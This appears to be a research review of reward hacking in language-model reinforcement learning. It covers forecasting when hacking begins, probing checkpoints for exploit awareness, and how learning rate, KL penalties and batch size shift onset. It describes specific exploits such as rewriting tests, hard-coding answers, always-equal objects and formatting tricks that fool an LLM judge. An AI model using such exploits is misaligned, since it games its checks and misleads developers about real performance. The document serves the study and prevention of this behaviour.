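One possible reason is that an average doesn't show which problems the model hacks. A starting rate of 1% could mean that the model hacks each of the 992 problems 1% of the time, or that it always hacks ten of them and never hacks the rest. In the second case, every rollout for a problem gets the same score, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. The rate also depends on what counts as a hack. In the runs with visible examples, many of the wrong solutions that passed the examples were ordinary mistakes and far fewer were clear hard-coding, but hard-coding eventually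 took over.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) changed the starting tendency directly. Their models had to combine a set of numbers into an expression equal to a target, and returned one file with the expression and another with the test that checked it. A model could pass by rewriting the test or by changing the target to a number it could reach. The gold reward came from checking the expression against the original problem.

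Before reinforcement learning, three models of about 3 billion parameters were fine-tuned on 2,000 worked examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained hacks. Every model was then trained by GRPO with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and eight rollouts per prompt. In all three models, hacking began latest with the 5% mixture. The mixture also affected the hack rate that two of the models reached. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, which reached about 80% with every mixture. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture, so that run has no onset under a 50% criterion.

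A model's starting tendency to hack matters when the model and settings stay the same, but it doesn't predict onset well across models. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 examples, of which 1.2% contained hacks. All the models began reinforcement learning with a hack rate near zero. Qwen2.5-7B started hacking within 100 steps and peaked at 80 to 90%, whereas Llama 3.1 8B never learned to hack under the same settings. The smaller models hacked less, but this comparison is harder to interpret because they trained all the weights of those models and used LoRA for the ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, at the same learning rate.

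### How the simulator works

SimHack replaces the language model with a table that lists, for each problem, the probability that a rollout is correct, a hack or something else. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities by sampling 1,024 answers to each problem from the untrained model.

At each step, the simulator takes the problems the recipe schedules and draws the required number of rollouts from each problem's probabilities. It then compares each rollout's reward with the rewards in its group, as GRPO does, and uses the results to update the probabilities for every problem, including those outside the batch.

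The simulator tracks the logarithm of the ratio of hacks to other failures on each problem, and does the same for correct answers. Let $\Delta$ be the change in one of these logarithms since training began. Leaving out a smoothing term that works like momentum, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t\Delta_t + b_t),$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate relative to that of the reference runs used for fitting. The term $b_t$ is the new push from the sampled rollouts, and $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the changes that earlier steps have made. For example, if a problem starts with 10% correct answers, 0.1% hacks and 89.9% other failures, hacks become as common as other failures when their $\Delta$ reaches ln 899, or 6.8.

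Each problem has two behaviours, a correct answer and a hack, and each behaviour can affect the others. With 992 problems, that makes nearly 4 million possible effects, far too many to estimate from a few runs. Deng and colleagues therefore gave each behaviour two short lists of numbers, one describing how it influences the others and one describing how it responds to them. They fitted these lists to the behaviour recorded in the reference runs. Repeating the simulation with different random draws gives a distribution of onset steps instead of a single step.

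In the simulator, the learning rate only multiplies each update, so halving it means the simulated onset takes about twice as many steps, as in the three-answer example. This relationship is built into the simulator and wasn't fitted to runs at different learning rates. The simulator also averages the signal over each problem's rollouts, so extra rollouts don't make the update larger. They only make the sample more representative and more likely to include a rare behaviour.

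The estimates are least reliable for the rarest hacks. If none of the 1,024 answers to a problem is a hack, the estimated probability is zero, which has no logarithm, so the simulator substitutes a small positive number. The choice of number can matter a great deal, because an exploit that starts at one in a million must rise about twice as far in log-odds as one that starts at one in a thousand, unless hacks on other problems raise its probability.

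### Forecasts for eight recipes

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, all with the same random order of problems, 16 rollouts per prompt and a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵. They then forecast the onset for the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes and ran each recipe ten times. For comparison, they used five of each recipe's real runs to predict the median onset of the other five.

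| Recipe for the larger model | Error of SimHack | Error of five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 0% |
| First random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Second random order (same as the reference runs) | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
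| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

SimHack also ranked the recipes more accurately. Its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual median onsets, compared with 0.67 for the forecasts from real runs.

The first row is probably a poor test of accuracy, because the runs at the lower learning rate seem to have been censored. Without that row's recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. If the recipe comes last in both the forecast and the results, it also makes the ranking easier to predict, and the rank correlation among the other seven recipes is about 0.78 for SimHack and 0.50 for the real runs.

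The comparison also exaggerates SimHack's advantage over real runs. The two groups of five come from the same ten runs, so if one group contains the early onsets, the other contains the late ones. The median of all ten runs always lies between the medians of the two groups, so a forecast equal to that overall median would have roughly half the error of the real-run forecast, or about 12%. SimHack's error of 11.3% is therefore about as low as we could expect in this test, even from an excellent forecast. Most of that error may come from variation between the real runs.

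A developer who wants to stop training before hacking begins would care more about early onsets than about the median, so Deng and colleagues also forecast the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset. Their error measure counts a forecast that is too late four times as heavily as one that is too early by the same amount. On this measure SimHack was barely better than the real runs, with average losses of 7.9% and 8.3% respectively. Its losses were between 14% and 16% for the second random order, the most-hacked-last order and 32 rollouts. These three forecasts were probably 18 to 20% too late. Forecasts that were too early would have to be off by more than 70% to produce the same losses, which is unlikely given the errors in the table. A developer who followed these three forecasts would probably have trained past the intended stopping point.

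The amount of computation saved depends on how many recipes the developer wants to compare. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model at 49 GPU-hours each. That total excludes the 1,024 starting samples for each problem, which add up to about a million answers, roughly as many as 20 average runs of the larger model generate. If sampling takes a third of a run's GPU-hours, generating these samples took more than 300 GPU-hours. This is still worthwhile when screening dozens of recipes, because the developer has to do it only once for each starting model.

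The fitted lists of numbers are specific to particular problems, so the simulator can't forecast onset on new problems without new reference runs. Deng and colleagues tested only one family of models. They recorded the rollouts, their labels and their rewards at each step, but did not report KL distance or test whether it predicts onset.

### Which settings moved the onset

The learning-rate result is consistent with slower training, though it gives only a lower bound on the delay. If the learning rate changed only the speed, an onset at 80 to 100 steps with a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ would move to about 187 to 233 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. Runs of the larger model with the rigged-test loophole lasted 193 steps on average, so many would end before onset. At 256 rollouts per step, the onset would move from 20,000–26,000 samples to 48,000–60,000. In separate comparisons that changed one part of the recipe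 at a time, Deng and colleagues report that SimHack generally captured the shift in onset caused by changing the learning rate, although not every simulated curve matched the real ones.

They also found that more rollouts per prompt can make reward hacking begin earlier, since a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. But they always drew 16 prompts per step in these recipes, so raising the rollouts per prompt from 16 to 64 also raised the total per step from 256 to 1,024. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of these two changes.

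An earlier onset in steps can still be later in samples. Suppose hacking begins at step 90 with 16 rollouts per prompt, after 23,040 samples. With 64 rollouts per prompt, an onset at step 60 would come after 61,440 samples. Only an onset before step 23 would also be earlier in samples.

The order of the problems had a large effect on onset, even with the learning rate and number of rollouts unchanged. Training on the easiest problems first led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues then designed other orders by hand and used the simulator to choose four promising ones. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones (random, easiest first, most-hacked first and most-hacked last). The share of answers that were correct without hacking, measured before onset, was also slightly higher, by 4.7% in relative terms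 (equivalent to a rise from 40% to about 42%).

Across all eight orders, the rank correlation between simulated and real onsets was 0.79. Deng and colleagues report no real runs with the hand-designed orders that the simulator ranked lower, so we can't separate the effect of the simulator's choice from that of the designs themselves. Even so, onset came nearly twice as late although the learning rate and rollout count did not change. A forecast based only on the number of updates or samples would not predict this delay.

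The simulator also identifies the problems where a hack most encourages hacking on other problems. One of the three highest-ranked problems asks for the number of ways to colour a grid. The model had written code for it that returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for everything else. A developer could inspect problems like this before training.

### Questioning the model during training

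Once a run has started, signs of hacking may appear in the model before its hack rate rises. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tested whether a model comes to understand an exploit before using it often. They call this understanding PRIME. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct by GRPO on competitive programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy reward and the full set as the gold reward. One exploit was to return an object that compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against.

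The researchers showed each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) the same solutions, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones. For each solution, they asked the model whether it was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of solutions for which the model's replies earned at least 4 on all three questions.

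The score reached 35% around step 124. By Beigi and colleagues' criterion, a hack rate of at least 25% at two checkpoints in a row, hacking began around step 164. The score therefore gave about 40 steps of warning, although they present the 35% threshold as descriptive and did not set it as an alarm level in advance. The gold reward peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12. If onset means that peak, the alarm came about 24 steps too late.

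The separate parts of the score rose earlier. The score for judging correctness passed a 25% threshold around step 27, the score for predicting what the tests would accept around step 47, and the score for explaining the exploit around step 103. The first two passed the threshold before the gold peak, but a model might also gain these skills while learning to program honestly.

Beigi and colleagues also checked whether using the score along with the current hack rate improved the forecast. They grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by score and current hack rate, then recorded each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

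| Hack rate now | Low PRIME score | Medium PRIME score | High PRIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model with a high score that rarely hacked was soon hacking more than a model with a low score that already hacked 15 to 30% of the time. This is good evidence that the score contains information that the current hack rate doesn't. But both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so checkpoints with high scores may just be later ones. Comparing the score with the step number, or with the recent growth of the hack rate, would show whether an easier forecast works as well.

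The score can also stay high after hacking has mostly stopped. Around step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward in one copy of the model. The hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the score stayed near 73%. In the original run, scores above 55% had meant that onset was at most about 20 steps away. The score seems to measure the model's ability to hack, and whether the model hacks depends on the reward. That ability still matters because hacking can return quickly. When they restored the proxy reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

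A threshold chosen for one model could also give false alarms on another. After training, Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 82%, the highest among the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models compared, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

They also looked for the same three abilities in the model's internal activations and found each one a few steps earlier than in its replies. But they located the relevant patterns using a checkpoint from step 200, after hacking had become common. To use this method as a warning, a developer would first need such a checkpoint from an earlier run. The solutions for the questions must also come from known exploits, so neither method is designed to warn of an unfamiliar exploit.

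The paper does not report the learning rate or batch size and does not vary either, so the 40-step lead may not apply to other settings. If a lower learning rate slowed the growth of both the score and the hacking, the lead would be longer in steps, but the model would change no more during it than at the original rate.

### Estimating very rare hacks

A hack that appears once in a million answers is almost impossible to measure by ordinary sampling. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate such rates with importance sampling, which draws answers from a second model that hacks more often and then corrects for the difference. If $q(y)$ is the second model's probability of starting its reasoning with the words $y$, and $p(y)$ is the probability for the model under study, the estimate is the average of

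$$E\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $E$ is 1 if the studied model goes on to hack after that opening and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the second model uses a particular opening in 1% of its answers, while the studied model uses it once in a million. Each hack after that opening counts as 0.0001 of a hack. If the studied model hacks in 40% of its continuations of that opening, the opening adds 0.4 in a million to the estimated hack rate. Finding one such hack by ordinary sampling would take about 2.5 million answers.

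EleutherAI made the second model by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-OSS-20b on exploits without reasoning. This copy then generated reasoning that tended to lead to exploits but was still fairly natural for the original model. The model under study was another copy, fine-tuned on different exploits. EleutherAI used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, because it made the experiments cheaper and more predictable. The experiments therefore do not show how well the method works during reinforcement learning.

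The estimates were poor when hacks were rare, which is when a developer would need them.

| Fine-tuning step | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Between steps 6 and 15, the estimate fell by a factor of 1,000 while the measured rate rose. The later estimates above 100% are impossible and show how much a few heavily weighted samples can distort the average. The early underestimates would be dangerous in a forecast. For a run of 50,000 rollouts, the step 1 estimate implies almost no chance of a single hack, but the measured rate implies about 15 hacks even if training never made them more common.

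The method missed most early hacks because they looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the reasoning that led to a hack contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, this had fallen to 16.7%. The second model usually reasoned toward an exploit from the start, so its reasoning rarely matched the ordinary reasoning behind the early hacks.

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a hack rate of 10%. They measured accuracy as the probability that a type that later exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5. Using checkpoints up to about step 14, importance sampling scored 1.0, while measuring the probability of example exploits directly scored 0.45. The average hack rate passed 10% between steps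 44 and 76, at least 30 fine-tuning steps later.

EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy test. It had only 16 cases, six of which were types of exploit that exceeded 10%. Of the ten that did not, eight came from models fine-tuned on unrelated data and only two from exploit-trained models, so the method mainly had to tell models trained to hack from those that were not. The method was also tested only on predicting whether hacking would exceed 10%, not at which step it would do so.

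## Does a higher learning rate bring hacking on sooner?

If changing only the learning rate changes when hacking begins, neither the number of updates nor the number of samples is enough to predict the onset. Hacking might still begin at the same value of some other measure of progress, whatever the learning rate. The two obvious candidates are the cumulative learning rate and KL distance.

Suppose hacking begins after 400 updates at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, with 256 rollouts per update. That is 102,400 samples and a cumulative learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴. A researcher then repeats the run at 1 × 10⁻⁶. If hacking begins at update 400 again, the learning rate doesn't matter. If it begins at update 800, the onset fits the cumulative learning rate. If it begins at update 1,100, the onset fits neither the sample count nor the cumulative learning rate, and the researcher would next compare the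 KL distances at the two onsets. The slower run has to be long enough to tell these cases apart, because stopping at update 500 without hacking would show only that the learning rate matters.

### How far an update moves the weights

Because Adam rescales each gradient, a weight whose gradient stays steady moves by about one learning rate per update. If the gradient is pure noise and Adam uses the usual averaging constant of 0.9, a typical move is about 0.23 learning rates, and successive moves partly cancel. After 100 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a weight with a steady gradient has moved about 10⁻⁴, while one with a noisy gradient has moved only about 10⁻⁵.

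The cumulative learning rate is therefore roughly the furthest a weight can have moved. How far it actually moved depends on how consistent the gradients were, and how much the model's answers changed depends on which weights moved.

The runs being compared must also train the same weights. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$. The model then uses $W + sBA$, where $s$ is a fixed scale and $B$ starts at zero. The first Adam update changes each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate, but the resulting change in $W + sBA$ also depends on $s$, the entries of $A$ and the rank, which is the number of columns in $B$. For example, if the rank is 16, the scale is 2 and the entries of $A$ are around 0.01, each entry of the sum changes by about 0.08 times the learning rate. A LoRA rate of 7 × 10⁻⁵ would then at first change the weights about as much as a rate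 of 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ when training all of them. This ratio changes as $B$ grows, so there is no fixed conversion.

### Ten times slower, with and without a KL penalty

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* compares learning rates more directly. The researchers trained models from the open Pythia family to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model as the proxy. In some runs they used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.05. In others they replaced it with an entropy bonus, which pays the model for answers that it considers improbable. The reward for an answer $y$ of length $|y|$ was then

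$$r(x,y) - \frac{\beta}{|y|}\ln \pi(y\mid x),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. They tried six values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5. Every run collected 64 rollouts at a time, lasted about one pass through the prompts and lowered the learning rate linearly from its starting value. As the gold measure, GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's summaries with reference summaries.

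The last column of the table gives each run's cumulative learning rate as a percentage of that of a run starting at 10⁻⁶.

| Model size | Added to the reward | Starting learning rate | Outcome | Cumulative learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized | 100% |
| 1 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 10% |
| 2.8 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Overoptimized | 10% |
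| 2.8 billion | Entropy bonus | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Overoptimized | 5% |
| 6.9 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Overoptimized | 100% |
| 6.9 billion | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 10% |
| All three | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Stable | 100% |

The smallest model overoptimized at the higher learning rate, but at a rate ten times lower it improved on the starting model. The entropy bonus doesn't explain the improvement, because the model did about as well at the lower rate without it. The number of updates and the batch size were the same at both rates, so neither the number of updates nor the number of samples can alone determine when hacking begins.

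The lower learning rate may only have delayed the hacking. If the rate falls linearly to zero, a run starting at 10⁻⁶ reaches the same cumulative learning rate in its first 5% of steps as a run starting at 10⁻⁷ reaches by the end. If hacking depends on cumulative learning rate, the slower run should hack only if the faster run began hacking within that first 5%. The stable runs at 10⁻⁷ are therefore best treated as censored. Training them for ten times as many updates would show whether they begin hacking later.

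The cumulative learning rate is a poor predictor across model sizes. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized at 5%, while the next smaller and next larger models were stable at 10%. The researchers ran each setting only once and warn that chance may explain part of this ordering, although the middle model failed with all six bonus sizes. For that model alone, the prediction is easy to check. It overoptimized before the end of the run at 5 × 10⁻⁸, so it should have done so within the first 29% of the run at 10⁻⁷.

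The KL penalty makes an even larger difference. With the penalty, the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed stable through 20 times the cumulative learning rate at which it had failed without one. We would expect this, because a KL penalty can hold the model at a fixed distance from the reference model however many updates follow. The cumulative learning rate can therefore predict when hacking begins only among runs with the same penalty.

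### Did KL distance agree across learning rates?

The researchers logged KL distance throughout training but give only one win rate for each reinforcement-learning run, so the step and KL distance at which true performance peaked are unknown at every learning rate. They report that the smallest and largest models stayed stable at KL distances similar to those where the middle one had severely overoptimized. A single KL threshold would therefore not have worked for all three sizes. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that true performance peaked at nearly the same KL distance for two model sizes.

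In the stable runs with the entropy bonus, KL distance grew roughly in proportion to the step count, whereas Gao and colleagues had found that it grew with the square of the step count. The falling learning rate alone may explain this. If the weights kept moving in one direction as the learning rate fell, and KL distance grew with the square of how far they had moved, KL distance would reach 19%, 56% and 88% of its final value at a quarter, half and three quarters of the run, which looks close to a straight line over that range.

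KL distance can also grow faster than expected from the learning rate. With the entropy bonus, the KL divergence between successive versions of the model increased during training, even though the learning rate was falling. Each unit of learning rate changed the model's answers more late in the run than early on, so equal increases in the cumulative learning rate did not mean equal progress.

The researchers attribute this drift to the entropy bonus. A KL penalty grows as a model moves away from its starting point, which pulls the model back. The entropy bonus grows whenever an answer becomes less probable, and nothing ties the model to its original answers.

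They also tested whether tighter PPO clipping would stop the drift. They cut the clip range, the relative change in an answer's probability at which clipping takes effect, from 0.2 to 0.0001, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model still drifted and overoptimized. One likely reason is that clipping does not limit the first update on a new batch. On the next batch, clipping applies to changes from the updated model, so small movements can accumulate without limit.

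The sign of the bonus also mattered. With the original sign, the smallest model overoptimized at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. When the researchers reversed the sign, so that the reward favoured answers to which the model already assigned high probability, it trained stably at that rate with bonus weights of 0.05 and 0.1. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve stably with any weight they tried. How low the learning rate must be to avoid hacking within a given number of steps therefore depends on the objective as well as the model.

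They found a similar pattern with SimPO, a method that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without new rollouts or a reference model. The smallest model overoptimized at 10⁻⁶ with every setting of SimPO's margin, the target gap between the two answers, but did much better at 2 × 10⁻⁷. This makes it less likely that the effect of learning rate comes only from the feedback between a model and its own rollouts.

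### What "aggressive" PPO changed

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) reports 14.45% reward hacking under "aggressive" PPO, the highest rate among the methods compared. The clearest documented change in the aggressive run was the removal of the KL penalty. The run used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a clip range of 0.2, one pass over each batch and 1,200 steps. The paper does not give the learning rates of the milder PPO runs, so the result can't be attributed to the learning rate.

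The 14.45% is the share of comparisons between checkpoints that counted as reward hacking in the aggressive run (37 of 256), not the share of answers that were hacks. Abahana trained models about the size of GPT-2 and compared their answers to the same 64 prompts at successive checkpoints. A change counted as reward hacking if the reward model's score rose while a Claude model's rating of helpfulness fell.

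Many comparisons showed no change in one or both scores. The table separates those in which both scores changed, using Abahana's counts.

| Weight of KL penalty | Comparisons | Both scores changed | Reward hacking | Hacking, as share of all | Hacking, as share of those where both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (aggressive) | 256 | 120 | 37 | 14.5% | 31% |
| 0.001 | 256 | 68 | 19 | 7.4% | 28% |
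| 0.005 | 128 | 7 | 1 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 128 | 11 | 1 | 0.8% | 9% |
| 0.03 | 128 | 35 | 12 | 9.4% | 34% |

The aggressive run changed more answers, but when both scores changed, hacking was about as common as in the runs with penalties of 0.001 and 0.03. In the aggressive run's 120 comparisons, the reward model's score rose in 63 and the judge's rating fell in 64. If the two had been unrelated, about 34 comparisons would have counted as hacking by chance, which is close to the actual 37.

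Judging by the counts, hacking may have become more common later in training. It made up 11% of comparisons between steps 200 and 400 and again between steps 400 and 600, then 19% between steps 600 and 1,000. But the last interval is twice as long, which gives the answers more time to change. The average scores changed very little. When Abahana treated changes smaller than 0.1 as no change, no interval in any run counted as reward hacking on average. We can't tell from these results when hacking began, and comparing learning rates would require runs that differ only in that setting.

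### Comparisons that hide the effect

In an older study, *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) deliberately varied the learning rate, but they varied other settings too. They studied models that earn higher rewards by writing longer answers without making them better. They trained all the weights of Vicuna-7B with PPO for 702 updates of 32 rollouts each. Their search covered learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, three clip ranges, four KL penalties, three reward limits and three rollout collection sizes. This gave 324 possible combinations, some of which they did not finish.

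They compared settings by the best GPT-4 rating reached at each average answer length, which sensibly keeps answers from winning through length alone. But for each of the other settings they pooled the results from all three learning rates, so one curve could combine a low rate's best results at one length with a high rate's at another. They found that tighter clipping improved the best ratings by about 2.5 points when they did not limit the reward, but they give no separate result for any learning rate.

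The choice of checkpoints would also have hidden an early onset. Chen and colleagues evaluated each run at step 500, at step 702 and at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. If true performance at the highest learning rate had peaked at step 200, the comparison might have included only later, worse versions of the model.

Recording only the proxy reward is worse still, because it favours whichever learning rate optimizes faster. One measure of success in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* has this limitation: the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. In the three-answer example, the proxy reward after 120 steps is 1.79 at a learning rate of 0.05 and 0.28 at 0.01. The higher rate looks much better, but its gold reward is −0.60, while the lower rate's is 0.26 and still rising.

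### Could larger steps prevent hacking?

A higher learning rate might instead make hacking less likely. Suppose the reward has a peak whose slope changes at a rate $c$ with distance from the top. A plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the top by $1-\eta c$. If $\eta c$ is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training can't settle there. This rules out peaks with $c$ above 40 at a learning rate of 0.05, and above 200 at 0.01. If exploits lie on sharp peaks of the proxy reward and honest solutions on flatter ones, larger steps could carry training past the exploits.

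Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a reason to expect sharp peaks to be unreliable. They assume that the true reward changes only gradually between similar answers. If the proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, it must then be wrong about at least one of them. Let $P$ be the probability that two answers sampled from the model lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward, and let $L\delta$ be the largest difference in true reward possible over that distance. They prove that the reward model's loss on comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

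$$2\,[\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)]^2\,P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $K$ is greater than $L\delta$. For example, if $K$ is 2, $L\delta$ is 0.5 and a tenth of the pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.013.

They also prove that such pairs are less likely when training ends on a flat peak. The proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which language models do not have. It also assumes a measure of distance between answers, which is hard to define for text. The proof also doesn't rule out a proxy with a broad, flat region of wrong answers. They acknowledge these limits and rely on experiments for language models.

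Their method, gradient regularization, subtracts a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. To estimate the effect of this penalty, they compute the gradient, shift the weights slightly along it and compute the gradient again. They then adjust the update using the difference, which reflects how sharply the reward curves. All the runs in the table used a batch size of 256 with eight rollouts per prompt. The learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁶ for runs with a KL penalty or no regularization, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for runs with gradient regularization.

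| Test and size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with a model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with a model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

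The instruction results are win rates against reference answers, and the maths results are true accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems. The collapse to 1.9% is the clearest case of hacking. In a similar run with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising. The model had learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient norm increased as the hacking began, as the theory predicts.

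The runs with the higher learning rate also had gradient regularization, so these results do not isolate the effect of the learning rate. They do show that a higher learning rate need not bring hacking on sooner if something else in the training changes. A set of runs on the harder MATH problems supports the same conclusion. The reward gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 1 for signs of step-by-step working, such as numbered lists. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest fifth of questions peaked at 15.2% at step 250 and was 14.3% at step 1,000. With gradient regularization and a learning rate two-thirds higher, accuracy reached 16.2% by step 750 and stayed there.

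Ackermann and colleagues' tuning results are weak evidence against the idea that larger steps alone protect against hacking. For each method on the 1.5-billion-parameter instruction task, they chose among learning rates of 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, and only gradient regularization did best at the highest. If larger steps were enough, we might expect the unregularized runs to have benefited from them too. But the team chose rates for good final performance, which depends on many things besides hacking. They also ran a separate sweep of learning rates, with a KL penalty and with gradient regularization, but do not report when hacking began at each rate.

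Another of their experiments shows why the learning rate could change more than the speed of training. They repeatedly reset the reference model for the KL penalty to the current model. In theory, five rounds with a penalty weight of 0.3 should produce the same model as one long run with a weight of 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with the resets. How a model is trained can therefore affect its true performance even when the proxy reward is similar, so changing the learning rate could in principle make the gold peak higher or lower as well as earlier or later.

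Any protection that larger steps provide may also come too late. In the runs with resets, the gradient shrank only after the proxy reward had levelled off, and the reward model's errors declined along with the gradient. But in the LeetCode runs, the exploit spread within tens of steps, while the proxy reward was still rising. A model that finds an exploit at that stage could be hacking in most of its answers before training reaches a peak, whether sharp or flat.

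## Does onset follow the number of updates or the number of samples?

Batch size sets how many samples go into each update, so varying it can help show whether onset follows updates or samples. Direct evidence about hacking is scarce. Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt made hacking begin after fewer training steps, but they changed group size and batch size together. Most other batch-size experiments measured accuracy or training collapse, so the case for either answer rests largely on theory.

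### Ways to change the batch

The table shows several ways to give the model more rollouts or more updates per step than the LeetCode default in the first row. These changes might affect onset differently.

| Change | Prompts per step | Group size | Rollouts collected | Updates per step | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 256 | 1 | 256 |
| More prompts | 64 | 16 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
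| Larger groups | 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Split the rollouts into four parts | 16 | 16 | 256 | 4 | 64 |
| Use all the rollouts four times | 16 | 16 | 256 | 4 | 256 |

### How soon a rare exploit turns up

If each rollout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an exploit, discovery depends on the number of samples, however they are divided into steps. A step of $n$ rollouts contains at least one exploit with probability $1-0.999^n$, which is 23% for 256 rollouts and 64% for 1,024. Four steps of 256 also have a 64% chance in total. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 rollouts, whether they come in 12 steps of 256 or three steps of 1,024.

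Reinforcement works differently because an update averages over its rollouts. One exploit among 1,024 rollouts has a quarter of the influence it would have among 256, but the larger batch contains four times as many exploits on average. If the extra rollouts come from extra prompts, each update therefore reinforces the exploit by the same amount on average. With plain gradient updates, onset would then take about the same number of updates but four times as many samples.

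GRPO gives a rare exploit more weight in larger groups. When the exploit is the only high-scoring answer in its group, its weight is $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the group size. That is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. Moving from 16 to 64 could therefore make hacking begin after about half as many updates but twice as many samples, as long as the exploit stayed rarer than one per group.

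Some trainers also discard samples. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncWebRL*, trained web-browsing agents with GRPO and skipped every group in which all attempts succeeded or all failed. They collected 16 mixed groups, or 128 attempts, before each update. They measured task success, not hacking, but such a filter could greatly increase a rare exploit's share of the training samples. If a model never solved certain problems honestly but exploited them in 0.1% of attempts, only about one in 125 groups of eight would be mixed, and nearly every mixed group would contain exactly one exploit. The model would then train on about one exploit in every eight samples instead of one in 1,000. The number of samples before onset could therefore differ greatly depending on whether the count includes the discarded rollouts.

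### The gradient noise scale

How much a larger batch helps depends on how noisy the gradient is. Let $g$ be the average gradient over all the rollouts the model could produce, and let $\sigma^2$ be the total variance of the gradient from a single rollout. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, define a simple version of the gradient noise scale as

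$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{|g|^2}.$$

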